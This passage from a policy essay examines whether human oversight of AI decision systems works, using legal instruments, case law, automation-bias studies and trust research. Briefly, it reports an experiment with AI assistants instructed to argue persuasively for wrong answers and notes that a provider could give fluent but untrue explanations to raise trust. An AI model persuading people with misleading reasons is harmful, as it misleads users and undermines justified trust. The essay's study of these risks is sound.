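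Even so, Amoroso does not think paragraph 103 creates a duty, because "should" expresses only a preference. The words "for instance" also suggest that there is no duty, although human oversight is the only example given. The dispute about Articles 31 and 32 may therefore matter less than it seems. If the report counted as context, an interpreter would have to give it more weight, but its wording would be just as cautious.

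The drafts are part of the treaty's preparatory work, so a government could also cite them to argue against a right to human review. It could argue that the negotiators considered an explicit right and deleted it, so Article 15 cannot contain one. But they may have deleted it because they considered it unnecessary. Either explanation is hard to prove because the drafting group's discussions are confidential.

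The parties could settle this without changing the treaty. Once it is in force, their regular conference can recommend how to interpret it. These recommendations will not be binding, but Ævarsdóttir notes that the parties should take them into account in good faith.

### Does a duty exist anyway?

Amoroso argues that governments must provide for human oversight even though neither the treaty nor its explanatory report requires it. He relies on positive obligations, duties to protect people's rights and not just to refrain from violating them. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), for example, the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for deaths in a methane explosion at a rubbish tip, because the authorities had known of the danger and done too little about it.

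His argument has four premises:

1. States must take effective measures against foreseeable risks to human rights.
2. AI systems that take or substantially inform decisions about people's rights pose such risks.
3. Human review reduces these risks.
4. Nothing else can replace human review.

If all four are true, states have to require human review, just as they have to require safety measures at a rubbish tip.

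The case law supports the premise that states must act against foreseeable risks, at least for the Council of Europe's 46 members. The United States, Canada and Japan are not parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, so the Court's judgments do not bind them, although Amoroso says other human rights bodies take a similar view.

However, Amoroso also makes the stronger claim that regulators must take "the most efficient general measures". The Court usually lets governments choose among effective measures, as it explained in *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), a case about deadly mudslides. The Council of Europe takes a similar approach to the AI treaty because it considers the parties best placed to decide how to regulate.

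The treaty also contributes less to the argument than one might expect, because it is not meant to create new human rights obligations. The duty, if it exists, comes from older human rights law and already applies to European states, whether or not they ratify the treaty. This helps Amoroso's argument while the treaty is not in force.

The premise that AI decisions pose foreseeable risks is also sound for the systems he has in mind. The Council of Europe lists welfare benefits, credit, recruitment, criminal justice and asylum as areas where AI could lead to human rights violations. Even if a government's program makes fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced, the remaining mistakes are foreseeable, and a state that knows about them should do something about them.

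Whether human review reduces the risks is an empirical question. Amoroso accepts that people are often biased, tired or badly informed, but argues that they make different mistakes from machines because AI systems detect statistical patterns without understanding what their inputs and outputs mean. The claim about understanding is controversial and becoming harder to defend as the systems improve, but his argument does not depend on it. It is enough if reviewers notice some mistakes that the system misses.

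Reviewers must also avoid adding too many mistakes of their own. Suppose a program decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 30 of these mistakes but changes 10 correct decisions reduces the number of wrong decisions to 30. If she corrects only five and still changes 10 correct ones, the number rises to 55. The Council of Europe lists automation bias among the well-documented problems with some AI systems, and Amoroso warns that time pressure and hierarchy can turn review into rubber-stamping. His premise is therefore true only of good human review.

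The claim that nothing can replace human review is the weakest. Amoroso defends it by saying that technical safeguards alone, such as an AI system that checks itself, are not an adequate substitute. Even if that is correct, a government could combine testing before use, independent audits, limits on what the program may decide, and a rule that payments continue until the office has resolved a dispute. People would do much of this work, but nobody would have to review every decision. The government could argue that these measures protect claimants just as well, and Amoroso would need evidence that they do not.

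He also thinks machines are unlikely to replicate human judgement in the foreseeable future. A duty that depends on this prediction would weaken if the prediction turned out to be wrong.

Much also depends on what counts as human review. Amoroso includes review after the decision, which covers appeals heard by a judge. Appeals to a person are hard to replace, partly because a claimant may have evidence that the program never received, such as proof that her form lay in the post room. But most European states already provide some form of appeal. Requiring an official to check each decision before it takes effect would change much more in practice, though such checks are also much easier to replace with other safeguards.

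A court could still reach Amoroso's conclusion in a particular case. Suppose a benefits office lets a program stop payments automatically, nobody audits the program, and appeals take a year. The government would have no other effective safeguard to point to, and a claimant who lost her flat while waiting for her appeal could plausibly argue that an official should have checked the decision first. Her case would be much weaker if independent auditors tested the program every month and appeals took a week.

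## Whether people can do the overseeing that is asked of them

An employee can have a stop button, training and full authority and still fail to stop a wrong decision. The texts on human oversight mostly assume that overseers will notice mistakes and correct more of them than they introduce. Psychologists and engineers have tested this assumption for decades, first on pilots and control-room operators and more recently on people who work with AI, and much of the evidence goes against it.

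### Green's survey of 41 policies

The best-known critique came out before most people had used a chatbot. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and papers on American tools that predict crime or child neglect. He sorted them by how much they ask of people:

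- Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes on its own, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
- Fourteen stress human discretion. In Canada, for example, a human must make the final decision in federal cases with a high impact.
- Seven call for "meaningful" human input. They include the European expert group's guidelines and a Washington State law on facial recognition.

Green thinks none of the three approaches reliably protects people. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding an employee who approves everything. Giving people discretion fails because they use it badly. London police officers who checked live facial recognition matches believed three times as many as were correct. American judges, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

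The policies that ask for meaningful input rely on explanations and on reminders to consider all the evidence. But in some of the studies Green cites, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias also persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

Green mentions a more encouraging finding only in passing. Staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their program's errors.

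He does have a good explanation for why oversight is so hard. Agencies usually adopt a program because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation".

### False security and misplaced blame

Green also argues that oversight rules can do harm, because they make flawed systems look acceptable. His main example is the *Loomis* ruling on COMPAS. The court was worried about errors and bias in the risk score and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court's concerns about errors and bias remain.

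Human oversight can also shift blame. Police in Detroit arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that facial recognition had not failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective and his commanding officer were at fault, but they had not chosen the system. The chief and the suppliers were responsible for that choice, and having a human reviewer allowed them to blame others for the arrest.

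Green wants to replace this with institutional oversight in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify in writing using an algorithm in the decision. He would ban some uses, such as police use of facial recognition. For the rest, the agency would have to show that the algorithm is reliable enough for what is at stake and that the decision does not depend too much on individual discretion. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also need experimental evidence that they can. In the second stage, the agency would publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it before anyone used the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has such a procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use without the council's approval.

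The Council of Europe treaty also relies mainly on institutions, but it does not require approval in advance. Green's procedure would have required the benefits office to find out, before buying the program, whether its officials could recognise a wrong flag. The weak point is the approving body, because a council that has to vote on dozens of programs a year could become as careless as the clerk who approves 400 decisions a day. Much would depend on whether the council had expert staff and enough time.

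### What reviewers have missed since then

Most of Green's evidence concerns risk scores and similar predictions. People now also review code, written answers and whole case files, and the results of newer studies are more mixed.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote software. They were confident in the results but missed silent defects, faults that produce no error message. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have revealed the particular fault. A recruiter would make the same mistake if she checked that every applicant had a score but not whether the scores made sense.

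Time pressure makes careful checking nearly impossible. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which four groups of three people had 20 minutes to find mistakes in an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They had better experiences when they concentrated on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the AI was likely to misjudge. The workshops were meant to explore how people experience this work and what would help them, not to measure how many errors they miss.

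Reviewers also check more carefully when they expect more errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reviewer checked briefs for wrong figures. When 30 per cent of the briefs contained an error but the reviewer had been told 3 per cent, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 per cent of the briefs. When it knew the true rate, it looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client.

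The reviewer in this experiment was an AI model, so the numbers don't directly measure human behavior, but people act in a similar way. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that automation bias is especially likely with reliable systems, because it is then rational to focus on something else. The accuracy figures in a provider's instructions are therefore more important than they seem. Exaggerating them misleads the employer and probably also makes the overseer less careful.

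Reviewers can do much better if the task is narrow and they have something to check against. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether a creditor's papers meet the legal requirements when the creditor asks a court to rule against a debtor who has not responded. With the assistant, which supplied citations, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points in a sample of 204. People made 62 per cent fewer errors about the balance of the debt when the lender wrote it off, 48 per cent fewer about the debtor's address, and 47 per cent fewer about the last payment and the time limit for suing. They also worked 24 to 34 per cent faster. The result shows that using more AI in a review does not have to make the reviewer careless, although these people were checking a creditor's claims with the help of AI, which is easier than finding the AI's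 own mistakes.

### Whether a person and an AI together beat the better of the two

Single experiments can mislead, so it helps to look at all of them together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on people working with generative AI. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. They measure differences in standard deviations to compare experiments that use different scales.

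People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. But in the 171 results that also covered the AI working alone, people with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

The same researchers had found this pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which mostly covered older kinds of AI and found a loss of 0.23. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that this loss disappeared when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, and that it depended on who was better at the task. The combination beat both people and AI alone when people were better, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better.

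These averages do not settle whether human oversight works, because many of the experiments tested people who used AI as a helper, and results varied greatly between experiments. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each step. Still, lawmakers should not expect that pairing a person with a program will alone combine their strengths.

Green concluded from earlier studies that explanations do not help people use a program's predictions well, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI assistance improved people's performance more when it came with explanations. The second finding is only a correlation, but both could be true. If an AI is usually right, an explanation that persuades people to follow it will raise their average performance and also lead them to accept more of its mistakes. Two earlier experiments are consistent with this. One found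 that physicians who were not specialists in reading X-rays benefited from correct advice with an explanation, and the other found that explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect advice in a hiring task. The hiring result matters more for oversight, because an overseer's job is to catch mistakes.

In medicine, an AI system has outperformed the kind of professionals who would probably oversee it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) presented a study of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses cases step by step by asking questions and ordering tests. It correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36 per cent with reference materials and 22 per cent without them. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

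The physicians were generalists, but a hospital would send many of the hard cases to specialists. The cases were also simulated, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study did not establish what happens to patients. Microsoft is planning a study in a hospital.

If one of these physicians had to oversee the system on the hard cases and replaced its diagnosis with her own whenever they disagreed, accuracy would fall from 83 to 36 per cent. She would add nothing if she always accepted its diagnosis. She is useful only if she can tell which of its diagnoses are wrong, and being a good doctor may not be enough for that. She may, however, have information the system lacks, such as that the patient has left something out of his medical history.

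### When a reviewer adds more errors than she removes

Suppose an official at the benefits office reviews 1,000 decisions, 50 of which the program got wrong. She catches 20 of the errors but wrongly overrides 38 of the 950 correct decisions, or 4 per cent.

| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| The program's errors | 50 | 30 |
| The official's errors | 0 | 38 |
| Total | 50 | 68 |

Her review has increased the number of wrong decisions by more than a third, even though she left 96 per cent of the correct ones alone and probably seems conscientious to her colleagues. She corrects 20 wrong decisions, so to break even she could wrongly override only 20 of the 950 correct ones, or about 2.1 per cent.

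The same reasoning works for any program that makes yes-or-no decisions. Let *e* be the program's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overrides. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

*w* < *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*)

Here *e* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.4, which gives 0.021. If the office buys a program that gets only 10 claims in 1,000 wrong, and the official still catches 40 per cent of the errors, the limit falls to 0.4 per cent, so she can wrongly override no more than four of the 990 correct decisions. The better the program, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. The official may also catch a smaller share of the errors, because people searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare.

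The office can monitor this without the formula by checking how many of a sample of her overrides were right. At least half of them must be right. In the example, only 20 of her 58 overrides were. Diagnosis is more demanding, because a physician who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

The result changes if she reviews only the claims that people complain about. Suppose 60 claimants complain, and 30 of them are right. If she is as accurate as before, she corrects 12 of those 30 decisions and wrongly changes about one of the others, so the total number of errors falls from 50 to 39. Her review now helps because errors are much more common among the complaints than among all claims. She would probably do better still, since claimants can send her new evidence.

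This is a good argument for the staff member described in UNESCO's Recommendation, who can hear a complaint and correct the decision, but 20 of the 50 errors never reach her. For this reason, Green objects to relying on complaints. Many people do not know that they can complain or cannot wait for an answer, and they are often the ones who most need the money.

### What the calculation leaves out

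The table counts every error equally, but wrongly stopping a family's income does far more harm than overpaying somebody by 30 euros. Suppose the 20 errors the official corrected were all wrongly stopped payments, and the 38 she added were all small overpayments. Her review would then be worthwhile if a wrongly stopped payment is, on average, at least 1.9 times as bad as an overpayment, and most people would say that it is. If she mainly stopped payments that the program had correctly approved, the review would be even worse than the total suggests.

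The calculation also leaves out accountability. Someone should have to answer for a decision, and an official who reviewed it is an obvious candidate, but the Detroit case shows how easily holding that official accountable becomes unfair. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Compared with those who had a meaningful choice, those who had none felt that they knew less and that their actions had less to do with the crash. Giving someone the title of overseer without real options therefore seems unlikely to make them feel responsible.

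Some people think dignity entitles a person who may lose her home to have another person consider her situation, even if a machine would decide just as accurately. Green cites a related argument that justice in an individual case requires human judgement if the decision involves ethical questions or depends on context. This is a serious reason to accept a few more errors, but it is a much stronger argument for a hearing in which the claimant can explain herself than for a 15-second check of her file that she never hears about.

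### Four conditions for effective oversight

If some overseers help and others do harm, the obvious next step is to work out what distinguishes them. Sterz and colleagues start from the aim of reducing risks and argue that an overseer is effective if, and only if, she meets four conditions:

- Causal power. She can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives her none, and neither does a workplace that routinely ignores her objections.
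- Epistemic access. She knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to choose an action that reduces it. She does not need to understand everything about the system.
- Self-control. She can decide what to do and then do it. Someone who has not slept lacks this, and so may someone whose job is so dull that no normal person could stay alert.
- Fitting intentions. She wants to reduce the risks. A racist who oversees university admissions could have all the power and knowledge he needs and use them to reject good applicants.

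Sterz and colleagues argue that someone is morally responsible for an outcome when they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. They summarise their view of oversight as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". This view also helps decide who is to blame when oversight fails. An official who has 15 seconds per file cannot know enough to spot most errors, so she is not responsible for missing them, though the manager who set the pace may well be.

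Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is enough, using words like "sufficient" and "fitting", because a factory robot and a hiring program need different kinds of oversight. Even so, their conditions reveal a gap in the AI Act. The abilities in Article 14 mainly concern knowledge and power, and the Act deals much less with whether the overseer is exhausted, bored or under pressure to agree with the machine.

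*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), by twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields, presents a broader framework that draws partly on the four conditions. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity whose effectiveness depends on whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. By this standard, an organisation with trained overseers and a detailed manual has no effective oversight if the number of harmful decisions stays the same.

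They divide oversight into at least three layers. In a hospital, the real-time layer includes a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report. The systemic layer includes a developer who notices over several weeks that the AI is getting worse and retrains it. The compliance layer includes someone who enforces legal and contractual duties, for instance by demanding that the supplier fix the system. Each layer can pass problems on to the others. At the benefits office, a person in the systemic layer could review the official's 58 overrides, find that 38 were wrong, and change her instructions. The official could hardly discover this herself while working on one file at a time.

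For each layer, Gaube and colleagues ask whether overseers have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They then ask whether overseers can act and whether a suitable action is available. They turned these questions into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave the work to the other. The template can help an organisation identify potential weaknesses in its oversight, but nobody has yet shown that organisations that use it make fewer harmful decisions.

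They also warn that people who rely on an AI get less practice and may lose the skills they need to check it. An employer could start with excellent overseers and have mediocre ones five years later without changing its procedure.

### Checklists and experiments

Authorities enforcing Article 14 have to decide what counts as proof that oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of doing this.

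An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the system has a stop button, that the overseer has been trained, and that she knows about automation bias. Checklists are inexpensive and predictable, which matters to small firms that cannot afford a compliance department. But the benefits official could pass every item and still increase the number of errors from 50 to 68.

The alternative is to give overseers a set of outputs, some of them wrong, and count the errors they catch. This measures what the law is about, but it takes a lot of time and expertise, and the result may not hold for a different workplace or after the next software update. For some risks, there is no agreed way to tell which outputs are wrong, because people disagree about what a fair decision would be.

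The test needs many cases. To be 95 per cent confident that the official wrongly overrides less than 2.1 per cent of correct decisions, the office would have to show her about 140 correct decisions and see no wrong overrides. If she wrongly overrides even one, the office would have to show her more. Planted errors are also a problem because they may be easier to find than natural ones.

An experiment on human oversight must count wrong overrides as well as missed errors. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable, based on 280 research runs that three experts judged without knowing how each had been produced. The paper counted it as a success when the person in charge refused to approve a study because of a design flaw. This measure suits the aim of keeping bad research from being published, but it would give a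 perfect record to a supervisor who found a flaw in everything, and a benefits official who worked that way could do serious harm.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by requiring an experiment if a checklist does not give a clear result. I would not make the experiment depend on an unclear result, because a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. A provider that sells the same hiring program to hundreds of employers could instead test its oversight design thoroughly once, and each employer could then use a checklist to show that it follows the tested design. Authorities would still have to run some tests in employers' workplaces, because an employer may give its recruiters much less time than the test participants had.

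### Bad jobs or an impossible task

Defenders of human oversight attribute the poor results to organisations designing the job badly. If someone fails when she has 15 seconds per answer, no information about where the AI is weak, and no reason to care, her failure is little evidence of what people can do. Faas and colleagues therefore treat oversight as a question of work design. Their participants wanted a clear role, some insight into the AI's decisions, a meaningful contribution and contact with other overseers, which are ordinary features of a good job that many oversight jobs lack.

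Some evidence supports this view. People rely less on an AI if they have to think about a case before they see its answer. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that they also like such systems less, so an employer that chooses software by how much its staff enjoy it may choose the wrong system. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work. Sterz and colleagues describe one way to do this, in which the program decides alone if only one answer is plausible and otherwise gives a person a short list to choose from. This was more accurate for some tasks.

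The choice of system also affects how much human review is needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* mentions two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review in 39.2 per cent of cases and the other in 29.6 per cent. An office that compared them by accuracy alone could choose the one that needs about a third more review.

Green accepts that better design can help, and says how much it can help is an open question. But he doubts it can solve the basic problem of asking people to correct a system that is better at the task than they are. He adds that even perfect reviewers would not make an unjust system just. If a city uses facial recognition to watch its residents, correcting false matches makes the surveillance more effective and harder to oppose.

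The defenders are right that human oversight should not be judged by its worst examples, but if they blame every failure on bad design, no result could count against oversight. The fair test is to define good design in advance, give overseers the time and information it requires, and measure whether they prevent more harm than they cause. Green's proposal would require agencies to do much the same before they use an algorithm. If the benefits official still causes more harm than she prevents under good conditions, the office should stop asking her to check every claim and have her handle complaints instead.

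## Trust: what the instruments promise and what the evidence shows

In several of the instruments, transparency and human oversight are meant to build trust in AI as well as protect people such as the benefits claimant. Governments hope that people who trust AI more will use it more. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) describes this as a strategy in which policymakers, who cannot order people to trust a technology, try to signal that it deserves their trust.

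### What the texts say about trust

In 2018 the OECD decided to form an expert group to develop principles that would "foster trust in and adoption of AI". In the preamble to the resulting Recommendation, the OECD calls trust "a key enabler of digital transformation" and the trustworthiness of AI systems "a key factor for the diffusion and adoption of AI". Trust is an attitude people have and trustworthiness is a quality of the systems, but the preamble does not explain how one leads to the other. The OECD also wants trustworthiness to become a "competitive parameter in the global marketplace", so that firms win customers by deserving their trust.

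UNESCO's Recommendation puts more weight on deserving trust. Under paragraph 12, people "should have good reason to trust" that AI can bring benefits, and thorough monitoring throughout a system's life is essential to trustworthiness. Paragraph 41 also links transparency and explainability to trustworthiness. Only paragraph 39, which gives transparency the aims of helping people understand and fostering trust, is clearly about people's attitude. The Recommendation offers societies "a basis to accept or reject AI technologies" and doesn't assume that more AI is better, so a country could follow it faithfully and end up using less AI.

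The European expert group's guidelines mainly describe the properties AI must have. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a web page that summarises them, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. A year later, the Commission's White Paper on AI shifted the emphasis to whether people trust AI. Laux and colleagues quote its statement that a lack of trust is "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". The Commission's remedy was an "ecosystem of trust", a set of rules that would give citizens "the confidence to take up AI applications". Its 2021 proposal for the AI Act aimed both to promote the use of AI and to address the risks.

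A firm can increase people's trust in a system without making the system deserve it more, or do the reverse. For example, a firm may raise trust in a faulty hiring program by running reassuring advertisements, without improving the program. If it quietly repairs the program instead, the program deserves more trust, but applicants may never hear about the repair.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

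To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will do what you expect. An applicant who uploads her CV to a hiring program relies on it to read the file, even if she dislikes the program and uses it only because she has no other way to apply.

Most researchers start by defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from the psychologist Roger Mayer and two co-authors. In Mayer's model, people are more willing to be vulnerable if they think the other party is capable, means well and has principles they agree with.

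Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make a system deserve trust. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 43 conference papers, notes that researchers also use the word for people's impression of those qualities. Surveys of people's trust in a system can measure only that impression.

Trust in a system is well placed when it matches how trustworthy the system is. People will misuse a system they trust too much and leave a good one unused if they trust it too little. The right amount of trust can also differ from person to person. Some programs that detect skin cancer perform much worse on dark skin, so patients with dark skin should trust them less than patients with light skin do. Laux and colleagues add that people whose group has suffered discrimination can reasonably distrust credentials that satisfy everyone else.

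Philosophers distinguish well-placed trust from justified trust, which is based on good evidence. A patient who has read reports that a program performs very well is justified in trusting it, but her trust is misplaced if the supplier forged the reports. This is a problem for any policy that relies on disclosure, because the evidence people receive may be false.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

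The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the European guidelines, called their central idea of "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense" because, he argued, only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also complained that companies had too much influence on the guidelines and would use the phrase to make themselves look ethical.

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the reasoning behind this objection:

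1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, has goodwill, or keeps to its moral obligations towards the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. So AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

On this view, they cannot be untrustworthy either, because the concept of trustworthiness does not apply to them. The philosopher Mark Ryan reasons similarly and wants to replace the term "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

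One way out is to reject the first premise and define trust without motives. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues, for example, think a physician trusts a medical AI if she is willing to rely on it without checking its abilities any further. Zanotti and colleagues doubt that this separates trust from reliance. The definition also implies that a radiologist who monitors a program carefully does not trust it. This is an odd consequence for human oversight, but it may be appropriate, since her patients can trust the hospital's diagnoses partly because she checks the program's results.

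Zanotti and colleagues instead start from the purpose of the notion of trustworthy AI. A program for detecting skin cancer might be very accurate in tests and still discriminate, or leave nobody responsible for a wrong diagnosis. They therefore want "trustworthy" to cover ethical qualities such as fairness and accountability as well as reliability. They treat trust in AI as related to trust between people but distinct from it. Both involve reliability, something beyond it, and a person who is vulnerable.

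This is a good argument that reliability is not enough, but a weaker one for the word "trust". A legislator could demand AI that is reliable, fair and accountable without mentioning trust, and the demand would still be complete. Zanotti and colleagues accept that a different word could be used. They also limit their argument to present systems and set aside the possibility that future ones could have their own motives.

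A third group thinks that trusting a system means trusting the people and institutions behind it. Arianna Manzini and colleagues, whom Baltes and colleagues cite, think that users need evidence about an assistant's design, its developer's practices and the outside bodies that oversee it. Metzinger's objection has little force against this view. The benefits claimant may trust the office that chose the program, or the official who can release her payment, and both can betray her and be held responsible for it. This view also fits the instruments best, because they place duties on governments, companies and their staff.

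The dispute also affects how to read surveys. Someone who says she does not trust AI may doubt its accuracy, the motives of the company that sells it, or the government's ability to control either.

### The implied argument

None of the texts sets out in full how transparency and oversight are supposed to spread AI, but the OECD's preamble and the White Paper need something like this:

1. Transparency and human oversight make AI more trustworthy.
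2. People notice that it has become more trustworthy.
3. They therefore trust it more.
4. Because they trust it more, they use it more.

The argument holds only if all four steps do. If each step held independently in four cases out of five, the whole argument would hold in about two cases out of five.

The European guidelines list transparency and human oversight among the requirements of trustworthy AI, so by definition both make a system more trustworthy. In practice, they do so only under certain conditions. Oversight can make decisions worse, as it did with the benefits official who corrected 20 errors and added 38. A label that says "AI-generated" does not change the system behind it. Information improves a system mainly when it reaches someone who can act on it, such as an employer who reads that a hiring program misjudges people with career gaps and buys a different one. Mehrotra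 and colleagues found that research on trustworthiness often concentrates on technical qualities and neglects the social setting, where these conditions would have to hold.

### Whether people notice

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four experiments whose hypotheses and designs the researchers had registered in advance. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their minds. The researchers instructed some assistants to argue for the right answer every time, some to do so half the time, and some to argue for the wrong answer every time.

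When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-correct assistant 67 per cent of the time and the always-wrong one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, participants followed the always-correct assistant 38 per cent of the time and the always-wrong one 48 per cent, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

The experiment was artificial in that its assistant was wrong every time. The questions were also hard: in a preliminary test, 90 students got only 47 per cent right, which is no better than guessing. But many people consult AI because they don't know the answer, and often nobody tells them afterwards whether the AI's answer was correct.

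The experiments suggest that prompt and truthful information about whether a system was right would help people notice whether it is trustworthy. The instruments provide little of this kind of transparency to the people affected. Under the AI Act, the accuracy figures for a high-risk system go to the employer or hospital using it. An applicant whom a program rejects once cannot tell from that rejection how often the program is wrong.

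In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 American adults, only 20 per cent said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. Using AI often does not seem to help much. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 American adults in July and August 2026. Among those who used AI every day, 82 per cent said they understood the basics of how it works. When judging whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49 per cent right on average, compared with 48 per cent for the whole sample.

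The same survey suggests that trust can change for reasons unrelated to the systems. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 per cent, while among Republicans it rose from 45 to 56 per cent. Both groups had access to the same chatbots with the same notices, so a change in the technology's trustworthiness is unlikely to explain why their confidence moved in opposite directions.

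### Whether disclosure raises trust

If transparency raised trust directly, the second step would matter less. But in many experiments, telling people about AI has had the opposite effect.

The best-known work is *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025). According to the University of Arizona's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire*, Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in every one, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. They found that disclosure made the use of AI seem less legitimate. Neither changing the wording of the disclosure nor making it mandatory prevented the loss of trust. *LLM or Human?* (2026) notes in an overview of such studies that the loss was smaller among participants who thought well of AI.

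These experiments measured trust in the person who used AI, whereas the instruments promise trust in AI itself. People may trust a colleague less for letting a chatbot write her report and still take the chatbot's advice themselves. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants followed an AI adviser 83 per cent of the time and a human adviser 65 per cent.

A smaller study comes closer to what the instruments ask for because it combined disclosure with a promise of human oversight. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), Prajod, Cools and colleagues gave 40 people news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. Some articles had no notice, and some had a single line about the use of AI. Others had a detailed notice that explained what the AI had done, stated that human editors had reviewed the text, and gave an address for reporting errors.

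The detailed notice lowered trust in the articles and the number of readers who wanted to subscribe, while the single line lowered neither. Readers checked an article's source more often with either notice, and most often with the detailed one. With 40 participants, the results are only suggestive, and the design cannot show which part of the detailed notice put readers off. Still, its mention of human editors was evidently not enough to reassure them.

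*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), however, describes a study by Akpinar and colleagues in which a disclosure notice made research abstracts seem more trustworthy. Without a notice, readers speculated about who or what had written the abstracts, and the notice ended this speculation. Readers who already suspect AI may therefore react better to disclosure than readers who assumed a human author. If so, the loss of trust could shrink as AI becomes an ordinary part of writing, although the University of Arizona describes this as an open question.

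The problem is also older than generative AI. Laux and colleagues mention the annual reports on animal experiments that the United Kingdom introduced to make science more open. The reports seem only to have made the public more suspicious of scientists and drug companies.

### Explanations that persuade too well

Many explainable AI researchers hope that explanations will increase trust. Baltes and colleagues report that explanations do not consistently increase trust, and that in many studies they reduced it. Lower trust can be appropriate. If an explanation reveals that a benefits program counted the same late filing twice, the claimant should trust the program less.

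Baltes and colleagues also report the opposite and more worrying result that people sometimes trust a system merely because it seems to have explained itself. Experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest the same. Some participants received only a statement of which answer was correct, while others could discuss the question with the assistant and hear its reasons. The conversations were much more persuasive. Assistants were more persuasive when arguing for the truth only if participants had been very confident of their own answer beforehand. Otherwise, good and bad reasons worked about equally well.

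A provider could therefore increase trust by having its program give a fluent explanation for every decision, whether or not the explanation was true. This would achieve the White Paper's aim of greater trust, but that trust would be less justified.

### Confidence in the rules

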